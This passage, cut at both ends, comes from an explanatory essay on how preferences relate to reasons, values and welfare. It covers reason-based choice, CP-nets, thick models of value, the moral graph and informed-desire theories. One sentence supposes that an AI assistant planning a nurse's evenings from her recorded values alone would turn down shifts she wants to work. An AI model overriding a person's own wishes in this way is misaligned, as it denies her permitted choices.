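| pay, ward, friend, rest | {pay, ward} | {friend} | {rest} | overtime ≻ dinner ≻ home |
| pay, friend, rest | {pay} | {friend} | {rest} | dinner ≻ overtime ≻ home |
| rest | ∅ | ∅ | {rest} | home ≻ overtime ~ dinner |
| nothing | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | overtime ~ dinner ~ home |

She weighs bundles the same way in every row, and only M changes. If she falls out with her manager and stops caring about the ward, she will go to dinner, even though she knows the shift would help the ward as much as before.

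Dietrich and List prove that this structure follows from two principles:

1. If two options have the same properties in M, she is indifferent between them.
2. If new properties start to move her, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options stays the same.

For example, neither dinner nor an evening at home helps the ward, so caring about the ward must not affect how she ranks them. The theorem also assumes that if two motivational states are possible for her, then the state containing only what they have in common is also possible. Given that assumption, her rankings across all her states obey both principles if and only if a single weighing relation generates them.

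A stronger principle would be that considering new properties never changes a preference when both options have them. Dietrich and List do not require this, and it is often false. The nurse may prefer a lively restaurant to a quiet one, but switch once she considers that her friend is grieving, even though that is true at both restaurants.

The weighing relation can represent a disposition to prefer some bundles to others, or a judgment that some bundles are better. Followers and opponents of Hume can therefore both use the model. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) also distinguish motivating reasons, which may affect the preferences a person has, from normative reasons, which may affect the preferences she ought to have. For example, the danger of reckless driving gives a driver a normative reason to slow down, even if it doesn't motivate him.

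This lets us describe how the two men who spent Saturday carrying boxes differ. Both ranked helping above sailing, but one did so because he had promised and the other because he expected to feel guilty otherwise. Someone who thinks only the promise should count can say the second man has the right preference for the wrong reason.

The model also shows how a change of motives can remove the dilemma in which two nurses each dodge unpopular shifts. Suppose each gets 2 if both cover their shifts and 1 if both dodge. If only one covers, she gets 0 and the other gets 3. Each nurse ranks outcomes by adding up the amounts that motivate her. If only her own amount motivates her, she prefers to dodge regardless of what her colleague does. If both amounts motivate her, covering beats dodging by 4 to 3 when her colleague covers, and by 3 to 2 when her colleague dodges. Sen described people in this position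 as acting on a different ranking from their own, whereas in this model they apply the same weighing rule to more properties.

### Could the reasons go into the options instead?

A defender of utility theory can reply that the options were badly described. If the nurse chooses between "a shift that pays extra and helps the ward" and "a dinner with a friend", the options already include her reasons, so an ordinary ranking can represent them.

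Dietrich and List accept one version of this reply. We can treat the weighing relation as a stable preference between options as the person perceives them, and let the situation determine how she perceives them. Someone who sees no difference between a caffè latte and a flat white will be indifferent, and may prefer one as soon as she notices a difference. Dietrich and List think psychological research may be needed to decide between this version and their own.

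They argue that people can change their preferences without learning anything new about the likely outcomes. A man fighting an alcohol addiction may stay out of a bar because he expects the tempting properties of wine to move him once he is inside, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine. People also switch back and forth between preferences as their surroundings change, which is hard to explain by learning, since people don't usually unlearn what they have found out.

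Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, explain why they would not define options as bundles of properties from the start. An observer does not know in advance which properties will move someone, and these may differ between situations. Some properties, such as being the last apple in the basket, also depend on what else is on offer. Dietrich and List adapt Sen's story of the guest who would not take the last apple. Polite Pauline always cares about size, but cares more about not taking the last fruit of its kind, so she takes an apple when offered two small apples and one big banana. Weak-willed William's motives change with the situation. He chooses as Pauline does unless the basket also holds a chocolate-covered pear, in which case the smell of chocolate makes him forget his manners and he takes the big banana.

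Without restrictions, either approach can fit any choices. If we can redescribe options freely, some ranking will always fit, as with the nurse's apples and pears. The same happens if the model contains a property for every combination of fruit and basket. Dietrich and List therefore require researchers to list the properties that might plausibly matter before explaining the choices. William's motives may differ between two situations only if the situations differ in some listed respect, such as whether there is chocolate. Economists who use ordinary rankings need a similar rule for options, but often leave it unstated.

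Listing properties is useful in practice because the same properties can recur in new options. Suppose the hospital offers the nurse a paid training evening with her friend. Her ranking of the three old evenings doesn't include it. If pay makes an evening better for her whatever else it offers, she should prefer the training to an unpaid dinner with her friend. Whether she should prefer the training to overtime depends on whether seeing her friend matters more to her than helping the ward, and her ranking of bundles above doesn't settle that.

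Schwarz, in *Dietrich and List on reasons*, describes the model as multi-attribute utility theory with attributes that can vary from one situation to another. He likes that theory but doubts that the model explains what a reason is. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea for its taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. A model in which only the cup's colour motivates you predicts the same preference. Swapping the cups would reveal the mistake, and Dietrich and List also allow researchers to use what people say about their motives. These methods help identify which properties motivate someone, but Schwarz is asking what it means for a property to motivate someone. If it means that the property is the person's reason, the model uses the concept of a reason without explaining it.

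He also points out that some reasons are not properties of what a person ultimately wants. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is your reason, but you care about staying dry. Similarly, the nurse may say she is working because two colleagues are ill. Their illness is the same whether or not she goes in, but it matters because patients will wait longer without her. A full account of her reasons therefore has to include both what she cares about in the result and what she believes her choices will bring about.

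### Preferences that depend on other features

The grieving friend is an example of a conditional preference, because the nurse's preference between restaurants depends on something else about the evening. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011) represents such preferences in a diagram called a conditional preference network. Each feature of an option is a point in the diagram, and an arrow from one feature to another means that the preference about the second depends on the first. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) uses the standard example of preferring red wine with meat and white wine with fish. Each preference holds only if the two options are otherwise the same.

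Suppose the nurse's evenings have three features, and she gives these answers:

- Company: she would rather be with her friend than alone.
- Place: with her friend she prefers a restaurant to home, and alone she prefers home to a restaurant.
- Bedtime: she prefers early to late.

These four preferences cover eight possible evenings. To compare two evenings, we look for a chain that leads from one to the other by changing one feature at a time, always for the worse. If she goes to bed early in each case, this gives

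friend, restaurant ≻ friend, home ≻ alone, home ≻ alone, restaurant.

No such chain connects a late night at a restaurant with her friend and an early night alone at home. Each evening is better in one respect, and the network doesn't show how much company matters compared with sleep. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend such networks partly because they can represent incomplete preferences. But a gap in the network may only mean that nobody asked her. If she would choose the late dinner without hesitation, the network is missing one of her preferences.

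When the arrows do not form a circle, the best evening is easy to find. We choose her company first, then the place, then the bedtime, so the work grows in proportion to the number of features. Comparing two given evenings can be much harder. According to *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009), that problem is NP-hard even without circles, which means no known method solves it quickly for every network.

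Conditional preferences are evidence about reasons. For example, someone who wants to eat at a restaurant only when she has company probably doesn't go for the food. But the network records only when a preference holds, not why. Two nurses could give identical answers, one because she is shy about eating alone and the other because she thinks eating out alone is a waste of money.

### From separate judgments to a choice

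Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model that starts earlier, with the judgments from which people construct their preferences. They object that "preference" is a thin concept, because it means only that one option ranks above another. A thick concept, such as honesty or cruelty, describes something and evaluates it at once. In their model, a decision has three stages:

1. Evaluate: the person judges the options separately by each concept that matters to her.
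2. Commensurate: she combines these judgments into a ranking as far as she can, and may leave some options unranked.
3. Decide: she chooses an action in light of the ranking, which may be incomplete.

The nurse might judge each evening by whether it is kind to her friend, whether it is fair to her colleagues and whether she can afford it. If the rent is due, she may decide by cost alone. In another week she may be unable to say whether kindness or fairness matters more, and choose without ranking them. If she has made similar choices often enough, she may act from habit without going through all three stages.

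This model differs from Dietrich and List's in how it treats judgments. "Pays extra" is a property anyone can check on a payslip, but to judge whether an evening would be kind to her friend, the nurse has to work out what her friend wants and whether a visit would help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, may have learned roughly how people use words like "kind", and that researchers could build this knowledge into a more structured model of how people think. The three stages help locate a disagreement, since two nurses may judge kindness differently, or agree about what is kind but give it different importance. But almost any choice fits some combination of judgments and priorities, so researchers would have to measure the stages separately to test the model.

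Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) try something similar by computer in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method uses observed behaviour and comparisons between courses of action to learn how well each course of action serves each value and how much weight a given agent puts on each value. As in the comparison of the hospital and school jobs, an option's overall worth is a weighted sum of its scores.

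Suppose dinner scores 0.9 for friendship and 0 for money, while overtime scores 0 for friendship and 0.6 for money. Suppose also that the nurse's two weights add up to 1. If she chooses dinner because it is worth more to her, 0.9 times her weight for friendship must exceed 0.6 times her weight for money, so her weight for friendship is above 0.4. Further choices would narrow the range of possible weights.

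This works only if the values sometimes conflict. If the best-paid shifts were always the ones that helped the ward most, her choices would not show which of the two she cared about. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test their method on simulated firefighters and on simulated drivers choosing routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and they run into this problem with the drivers. Simulations can show whether a program recovers the values built into an artificial agent, but they can't show that people's concerns take the form of a weighted sum. A weighted sum would rank every pair of options and so rule out the gaps that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to keep. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues also have to give the program a list of values to look for.

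### How AI researchers treat values

Many researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values, do not model values separately from preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on the subject for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They report that 79 per cent of the papers neither defined nor described "values", and that 82 per cent used preferences to stand in for values. Only 9 per cent based values on principles. The researchers typically relied on people or other models to compare pairs of responses. In 91 per cent of the papers, they did not say whose values they meant.

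The sample favours this result. Smart and colleagues began with four influential papers, all closely connected with training AI on human feedback, and collected 576 papers that cited them. They sorted these by number of citations and kept the ones that were really about values. Researchers who cite work on learning from preferences are likely to use preferences themselves, so the 82 per cent figure describes this line of research better than it does the whole field.

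Some of the classifications are also unreliable. Smart and colleagues had at least two of their team read each paper and answer a fixed list of questions about it. They report average agreement of around 85 per cent, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70 per cent. The table shows the figures for five of these questions, along with alpha, an agreement score that allows for chance (1 is perfect).

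| Question about the paper | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat values as preferences or as principles? | 85.5% | 0.373 |
| Does it define value? | 75.1% | 0.247 |
| Does it recognise one basic value or several? | 54.0% | 0.349 |
| Is its account of values thin or thick? | 52.8% | 0.073 |
| Does it treat values as fixed or changing? | 51.0% | 0.204 |

Smart and colleagues call an account of values thin if it is purely instrumental and calculating, and thick if it describes values in their social setting. They classed 66 per cent of the papers as thin and 3 per cent as thick, but the readers agreed so little (alpha = 0.073) that these percentages mean little. The low agreement is also a reason for caution about building models on this distinction. The finding that 79 per cent of the papers give no definition of "values" is less certain than it looks. The readers agreed three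 quarters of the time, but two readers who each answered "no definition" at random for 79 per cent of the papers would agree about two thirds of the time. It is still safe to conclude that many of the papers leave "values" undefined, since the readers also collected passages in which researchers switch between "values", "preferences" and "intentions".

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues for "thick models of value", in which not everything counts as a value. Its argument begins with three objections to preference orderings.

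The first problem is that a ranking mixes values with everything else that influences choice, including addiction, fashion and social pressure. A person who puts her career before her relationships has the same ranking whether she is ambitious or afraid of disappointing her parents. Economists can exclude choices made under bad conditions, but to decide which conditions are bad, they need some idea of what is good for people. They also need such an idea to decide what to ask. To find out whether the nurse values integrity, a researcher has to know that integrity shows when telling the truth is unkind or keeping a promise requires a sacrifice.

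The second complaint is that a ranking cannot represent justifications. Someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or look after her health so she can be there for her children. When two groups disagree about free speech, each can give reasons that can change minds. If we record only that the groups have opposite rankings, the disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

Finally, Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences misrepresent social life. People who bow in greeting are showing respect, and bowing means this only because of a shared practice. People also ask what someone in their role should do, or what would happen if everybody acted as they do, not only which outcome they would like best.

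These complaints apply to bare rankings, but less clearly to the richer models above. Dietrich and List's model distinguishes the ambitious person from the fearful one, and a wide enough set of options can reveal an unwanted craving. But these models lack a rule for which motives count as values. Dietrich and List leave that to whatever moral or prudential theory the user adopts.

One alternative to a ranking is to write values down. Developers already give AI models written principles, such as being helpful, harmless and honest. Edelman and colleagues call this approach "values as text" and think it leaves too much open to interpretation. If a student asks a model for the answers to a take-home exam, being helpful might mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. Developers who add a principle after something goes wrong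 can't foresee how it will interact with the others. People asked for their values may also reply with slogans, such as "Abolish the Police" or "Family Values", which may express a considered view or only loyalty to a political side.

This is a good argument against short lists of principles. But a text can include reasons for each principle, examples, and instructions for when principles conflict, as a hospital's guidance to new nurses does. Edelman and colleagues similarly exempt the law from their criticism because it has precedents and procedures for interpretation, so their objection is to text without such structure.

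They describe four ways of limiting what counts as a value, which a model can combine:

- By topic or form. A model might accept only things that are part of living well, and exclude those that are merely a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth.
- By connection with practice. A rule might count as a norm only if a community accepts it, and a value only if it came from grappling with real moral situations or if people accept it as justifying what they do.
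- By fitness. Honesty might qualify because it proves useful to different people in many situations, and a norm might qualify because people with divergent interests could justify it to one another.
- By improvement. A new value might have to correct an error or omission in an old one. Someone torn between honesty and tact might come to see both as parts of respect, which would help her decide when each should come first.

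Edelman and colleagues themselves list as weaknesses that the approach is "still mostly theoretical" and has few implementations.

### The moral graph

Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe one of these implementations in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024). They define values as the criteria people use to make choices, excluding merely instrumental ones. They tried their method with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. One was how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion.

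A language model interviewed each participant about what they would pay attention to in choosing a good response. Someone might look for words that would be kind, or that would help the girl think for herself. The model then summarized each answer as a short description of a value. Asking people which advice they preferred would have split them into two camps, and asking for their principles might have produced "pro-life" and "pro-choice". After the interviews, participants read about people who had moved from one value to another and said whether those people had become wiser. The researchers drew an arrow between two values when participants agreed that one was wiser than the other in that situation. The resulting network is the "moral graph".

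Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89.1 per cent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value did not come out on top. They also report that the values of people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often rose to the top, although nobody had named these people as experts beforehand.

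These results are encouraging, given how divided Americans are on the question. However, people can feel well represented by a flattering description, and few would object to being told that they value compassion. The ratings do not show that the graph captures what people care about most, or that it would settle a case in which kindness and supporting the girl's own judgment led to different advice. A stronger test would use each participant's recorded value to predict which new responses they would approve of, and compare those predictions with ones based on their earlier preferences.

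The interviewer could also influence the values people express in these interviews. Edelman and colleagues warn that when people discuss their values with an AI system at length, it becomes hard to distinguish what they would have said unprompted from what they merely accepted. Researchers could check for this influence by having several interviewers, human and artificial, speak to the same people and comparing the values each records.

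Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman later worked on *Full-Stack Alignment*, which uses the moral graph as a case study. The paper extends the idea to AI assistants, negotiation, markets and regulation, mostly as proposals for further research.

### Does a grammar of values take sides?

Edelman and colleagues compare thick models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence but doesn't determine what anyone says. They say they are committing to a view about the structure of values, not to a moral theory such as utilitarianism.

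A critic can reply that restricting the form a value can take also excludes some values. Discussing abortion, Edelman and colleagues class "follow Biblical teachings" as a blanket ideological statement, like "pro-life" and "pro-choice". For some believers, obeying scripture is the value itself, and they would deny that it stands for something else, such as compassion. If they are repeatedly asked what they attend to beyond obedience, the interview may record a value they regard as secondary. Similarly, if a value must be part of living well, someone who thinks duty matters regardless of how it affects her life will find her view hard to express.

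The idea of improvement raises the same problem. Edelman and colleagues argue that preference models represent the rejection of slavery as an arbitrary change in what people want. They are right that a ranking cannot show why the change was progress. But calling it progress is a moral judgment, and people who disagree about whether a change was for the better may also disagree about what counts as correcting an error. They reply that their tests assess improvement from the standpoint of the person or community that holds the values. This makes the tests less partisan but also weaker, since a community can regard a change for the worse as a correction.

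Preference orderings are still not neutral, because somebody has to choose the options and the conditions under which people rank them. A thick model at least has an explicit rule that people can dispute. The greater danger is that whoever uses the model forgets what the rule left out. If the nurse says she cares about money, an interviewer will ask what it is for. She may answer that she wants to support her mother, which the interviewer can record as a value. But if she says she simply likes having money, the rule excludes her answer. An assistant that helped her plan her evenings using only her recorded values would then turn down shifts she wants to work.

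## Is something good because it is preferred?

Someone might defend refusing the nurse extra shifts by saying they would do her no good. She could reply that they are good for her because she wants them. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can similarly ask whether people prefer something because it is good, or whether it is good because they prefer it.

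The two answers can agree about almost every case. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, points out that most people want not to be deceived. On one theory, this preference is what makes deception bad for them, while on another, they have the preference because deception is bad for them. The theories give different results only for someone who, knowing all the other facts, doesn't mind being deceived.

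### Welfare as getting what one wants

The view that things are good because people prefer them is most popular as a theory of welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes for her. In its simplest form, which Heathwood gives in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a person benefits whenever something she wants comes about, and benefits more the more strongly she wants it. She need not enjoy it or even know that it happened.

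Economists came to this theory partly because welfare was hard to measure. In 1920 Arthur Pigou still thought welfare consisted of states of consciousness, but he could measure these only through what people would pay for things, and so through their desires. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated satisfied preferences as welfare itself. As Hausman (2022) notes in *Enhancing welfare without a theory of welfare*, they could then let individuals determine what makes their own lives better or worse. John Harsanyi made this a principle, which he called preference autonomy.

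Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development*, rejects the theory as a basis for politics but agrees that it comes from respect for people and a reluctance to impose anything alien on them. But respect is a weaker argument for the theory than it seems, because someone can believe that the nurse is making her life worse and still think that nobody may interfere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* makes the general point that theories of welfare have no direct moral implications.

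Peter Railton argued more directly in 1986 that what is good for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. It is hard to see how a season ticket to the opera could benefit someone who would be bored by every performance. The theory also explains why many people would refuse to spend their lives attached to Robert Nozick's imaginary "experience machine", which would give them any experiences they liked. On the machine, a woman who wants to write a great novel would believe she had written one, but she would not have got what she wanted.

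### Mistakes, strangers and sacrifices

Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Most defenders of the theory respond by counting only informed preferences, but Heathwood thinks the simple theory needs no change. He argues that eating the pie is good for him in itself but bad for him overall, because being ill will frustrate his other desires, such as his desire to go on a hike. This reply works for any mistake whose effects the person will mind.

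Parfit's best-known objection applies even when a preference rests on no mistake. You meet a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and you strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and years later he recovers without your knowing. The simple theory implies that his recovery makes your life go better, which Parfit finds implausible.

Parfit considers counting only desires about one's own life. Suppose you are in exile and can never hear from your children. If an avalanche kills one of them, your life does not go worse on this version of the theory, however much you wanted the child to live. But if your children's lives go badly because of mistakes you made in bringing them up, your life does go worse, because you wanted to be a successful parent and were not. This distinction is attractive, but Heathwood thinks such restrictions may exclude too much. Some people want their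 team to win as intensely as they want anything for themselves, and a victory seems to benefit them. He suggests requiring instead that the person be aware of getting what she wanted. This implies that the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit you, but also that your spouse's secret affair doesn't harm you, and many people think it does.

Self-sacrifice is a problem for any theory that ties welfare to a person's overall preference ranking. Suppose the nurse gives a kidney to a stranger, knowing that it will harm her. If she prefers to donate, all things considered, the theory implies that donating is best for her, and so she sacrifices nothing. Leaving moral commitments out of her preferences doesn't solve the problem. Hausman (2011) argues in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare* that the theory would then imply she is worse off whenever she does her duty against her other preferences, but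 doing right is sometimes good for people.

Heathwood replies that welfare depends on the sum of a person's fulfilled and frustrated desires, not on which outcome she ranks first. Suppose the nurse's desire to donate has a strength of 10, and the pain and tiredness afterwards will frustrate later desires with a total strength of 15. Donating gives her 10 − 15 = −5, and refusing gives her −10 + 15 = 5. She can therefore do what she most wants and still make a sacrifice. But her welfare then doesn't follow her ranking of the two outcomes, so an economist who knew only the ranking would get it wrong.

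Adding up satisfied desires also implies that an addiction can make a life better. Parfit imagines offering you a drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake each morning with an intense desire for another dose, which he will always supply. If that desire has a strength of 8 and your regret at being addicted has a strength of 3, each day adds 5 to your total. Few people would accept the offer. One could ignore desires that a person would rather not have, as Frankfurt's work on addiction suggests, but Parfit shows that this excludes too much. Someone in agony intensely wants the agony to stop and would prefer not to have that desire, so the revised theory implies that her agony isn't bad for her. Parfit thinks it better to count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would prefer a life without the addiction, so on this view taking the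 drug would make your life worse. Heathwood objects that some people, and all or most animals, have no preferences about their lives as a whole, yet their lives can still go well or badly.

### Counting grass

John Rawls described a man of great intellectual talent whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in parks and on lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could instead make great progress in applied mathematics and still prefers counting grass, so giving him more information won't change his preference.

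A defender of the preference theory can accept that counting grass is the best life for the grass-counter. We may feel that he is wasting his talent, but the loss may fall on the people who would have used his mathematics, not on him. The defender can reply in the same way to Parfit's harsher example, a man who most wants to cause as much pain as he can without being caught. His life could be good for him and morally appalling. It would be easier to accept that the grass-counter's life is good for him if he enjoyed counting, but then his enjoyment, rather than his preference, may make it good.

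### Preferences shaped by deprivation

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to describe adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. Amartya Sen applied the idea to people in lasting poverty, who may learn to want very little.

Nussbaum describes an Indian woman, Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion, but did not protest. Nussbaum also met women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had been severely malnourished and had lacked reliable clean water, but had not considered their condition unhealthy. After a government programme taught them otherwise, they began demanding clean water, electricity and a health visitor. If welfare depended only on how many of their current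 desires were fulfilled, the programme would at first have made them worse off, because it gave them desires that were not yet met.

A defender of preference can answer that being resigned to something is different from preferring it. Jayamma's silence shows that she didn't expect equal pay, but it doesn't show that she preferred unequal pay. Nussbaum herself is unsure whether to call a woman's readiness to put up with abuse a preference. She also reports that the women in Andhra Pradesh would not choose to go back to their old lives, which suggests that they preferred having clean water once they could compare life with and without it.

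This reply fails for a woman who has considered equal pay and sincerely thinks that women should earn less. The objection to her preference can't be only that it is adaptive, since a violinist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching has also adapted, and there is nothing wrong with her preference. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many such preferences are fully rational, and distinguishes them from the rest by how the person herself appraises them. The violinist's preference passes that test, but the preference of a woman who endorses unequal pay may pass too. To explain what is wrong with the woman's preference, one has to say that the arrangement she adapted to is unjust or bad for her, whatever she thinks of it.

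Nussbaum looks for a position between treating all existing preferences as equal and treating them as irrelevant. She begins with an independent argument for a list of central human capabilities, such as bodily health and integrity, and uses people's desires as limited additional support for the list.

### What an improved self would want

Many defenders of the theory appeal to idealised preferences, which are those a person would have if she were better informed or more rational. Someone raised in a monastery from early childhood may choose to remain a monk only because he cannot conceive of life outside as a cook or gardener. In 1979 Richard Brandt proposed testing desires by whether they would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Harsanyi appealed to the preferences a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind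 suited to rational choice.

The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might want caviar if he fully appreciated it, but that giving it to him now would do him no favour, because he hasn't acquired the taste. Railton's version avoids this problem because the informed self acts as an ideal adviser, and what counts is what she would want for her actual self. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to have clear fluids.

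Connie Rosati doubts that such an adviser would have any authority. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser needs empathy to grasp how much this hurts them. If she has none herself, the adviser's wishes may mean as little to her as a chocolate-lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate. This is a problem for Railton because his own argument requires a person's good to attract her, and what the adviser wants for her may not.

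Rosati also doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate very different lives. Understanding a life of sympathy from the inside takes a different sort of character from understanding a life of obtuseness, and anyone who could do both might have no stable character from which to prefer either. David Sobel raised a related problem in 1994. If the adviser samples the lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. Someone who remembers city life, for example, cannot know what it is like to have known only a monastery. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must recover all the memories at the end, and it is unclear why her reaction to that shock should determine what is good for anyone.

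David Velleman objected to Brandt in 1988 that facts can be vivid in more than one way. A film of a factory farm and a table of figures may convey the same facts but leave a viewer with different desires. Asking for the most vivid presentation doesn't help unless we know which kind of vividness matters.

The adviser may also lack goodwill. Heathwood imagines an adviser who despises his ignorant actual self and thinks, "If I'm ever that ignorant and uncultivated, then shoot me". We could stipulate that the adviser wants only what is good for the person, but then the theory would be circular, because it would define what is good for her as what someone who wants her good would want for her.

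Some of these objections apply only to theories that require too much information or rationality. Norlin thinks Rosati has not shown that the adviser is impossible, and that her arguments leave room for a version that requires only as much information as the person could take in. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers Rosati's worry about authority by counting a person's ideals among the things that move her. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also replaces the requirements of complete information and perfect rationality with accurate information and reasonable consistency, to a degree that can vary with the person and the choice.

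This makes the theory usable, but someone must still decide how much information is enough, such as whether the monk should read about gardening or try it for a month. The obvious reason for a trial is that it would help him find out which life is better for him, but this assumes there is already a fact about which is better. The philosopher David Enoch raises this objection to idealisation in general. We trust a thermometer more in good conditions because it measures a temperature that doesn't depend on the thermometer. If preferences create what is good instead of detecting it, we need some other reason to favour the ones formed in good conditions. Fumagalli accepts that reconstructing informed preferences takes evaluative assumptions, but replies that any judgment about welfare does. This is a fair defence of the method, though it gives up on defining welfare without relying on any view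 of what is good.

### Preferences as evidence

If preferences detect what is good, they can be useful without creating it. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, propose that economists treat them as evidence of welfare. Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, lists the conditions under which a person's choices are good evidence:

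1. She has true beliefs about what her options are.
2. She is a competent judge of what is good for her.
3. She is choosing with the aim of benefiting herself.

On this view, the hard cases are those in which preferences are poor evidence of welfare. The pie-eater fails the first condition, a woman whose upbringing taught her to expect little may fail the second, and the kidney donor fails the third. The shoppers who offered money to save wild birds were probably not thinking mainly of their own welfare, so their answers are weak evidence of how much they would benefit from the birds' survival. Hausman (2012) concludes in *Why Satisfy Preferences?* that there is little reason to satisfy preferences that are not good evidence of welfare. Hersch mentions another possible reason to satisfy them, which is that a democratic government ought to carry out the will of its people.

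To check the second condition, an economist must already know something about what is good for people. Hausman thinks platitudes are enough, such as "illness makes people worse off" and "enjoyment makes people better off." People know these things without a theory of welfare. But where a platitude applies, economists can tell what is better for people without any data about their choices. Hersch therefore reads Hausman as extending the method to similar cases that no platitude covers.

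Hersch's own objection is that platitudes can support other measures equally well. Suppose nurses choose twelve-hour shifts when a hospital offers them, but report being less satisfied with their lives a year later. Common sense suggests that people usually know both what suits them and how satisfied they are, so Hausman's account gives no general reason to trust the choices over the survey. In a particular case, researchers might find that the nurses had underestimated how tired they would be, which would count against the choices. Without such an explanation, the disagreement remains. Sarch (2015), in *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, also argues that the evidential view doesn't yet fully solve the problem it was meant to solve.

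### What it is fitting to prefer

Treating preferences as evidence leaves open what they are evidence of. Fitting-attitude accounts, which go back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, offer an answer:

A is better than B if and only if it is fitting to prefer A to B.

A preference is fitting when its object merits it, as a brave act merits admiration. Betterness is still tied to preference, but to the preferences people ought to have, which may differ from their actual ones. The features of the options make a preference fitting. For example, equal pay is better for Jayamma because of what it would do for her life, and she would have reason to prefer it even if no amount of information made her want it.

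Stephen Darwall has given an account of this kind for welfare, on which something is good for a person if one ought to want it for her sake, insofar as one cares about her. This account handles the case of the kidney donor well. She may have excellent reasons to donate, but a friend thinking only of her would want her to keep the kidney.

Fitting-attitude accounts are also a response to an objection that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Aristotle, that we want things because we think they are good, not the reverse. For example, people want to write a great novel because they think it is worth writing. A preference theorist can reply that a novelist's desires can be what makes the novel good for her even if she isn't thinking about them. This reply is consistent, but if she thinks the novel would have been worth writing even if she hadn't wanted to write it, the reply implies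 that she is wrong about why it is worth writing.

The main difficulty is to say what "fitting" means. Suppose a demon will torture you unless you prefer a saucer of mud to a good meal. You then have a powerful reason to prefer the mud, but the mud is no better than before. Defenders of the account answer that the threat is a reason to have the preference but doesn't show that the mud merits it. This distinction is right, but it is hard to draw without saying that the mud merits the preference only if it is better, which would make the account circular. According to *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011), Griffin accepts that goodness comes first and holds that it is reasonable to desire only what is good.

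### A ranking that nobody holds

Judgments about goodness take the form of a ranking, as preferences do, but this doesn't mean that goodness comes from preference. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome applies the axioms of decision theory to the relation "better than" instead of to anyone's preferences. If the relation meets them, utilities describe how good things are rather than what someone wants.

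Suppose a hospital has a limited supply of a painkiller for two patients, each of whom cares only about his own pain. The table shows how many hours of relief each would get.

| | First patient | Second patient | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first patient's ranking is A ≻ B ≻ C, and the second's is C ≻ B ≻ A. If total relief is what matters, B is best and A and C are equally good. This ranking is complete and transitive, and the totals represent it, but neither patient holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly allows for a betterness relation that matches no individual's wishes. Someone who thinks that all goodness comes from preferences can still say that this ranking derives from what the two patients want, so the example shows only that the structure of a ranking doesn't settle Socrates' question.

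Betterness may even fit the axioms more closely than preferences do. Broome holds that "better than" is transitive, like "heavier than", because all comparatives are. The stamp collector's preferences can form a cycle, which transitivity rules out, so if Broome is right, at least one of her preferences is not for the better stamp.

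## Which preferences should count when a person's choices conflict or change?

The stamp collector's cycle shows that something is wrong with her preferences, but not which one she should give up. Anyone who makes decisions for other people can face the same problem. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students received a coffee mug and said at what prices they would sell it, while others chose between a mug and various sums of money. Both groups could go home with either a mug or money, yet the median value of the mug was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that the difference seems irrational, but point out that this doesn't tell us whether the sellers' value is too high or the choosers' too low.

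### A rule that never overrules a choice

One response is to rely only on what a person's choices agree about. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, separate the options from the conditions under which she chooses, such as the order of a list or the time of day. These conditions may affect what she picks, but they are not part of what she gets. The rule is then:

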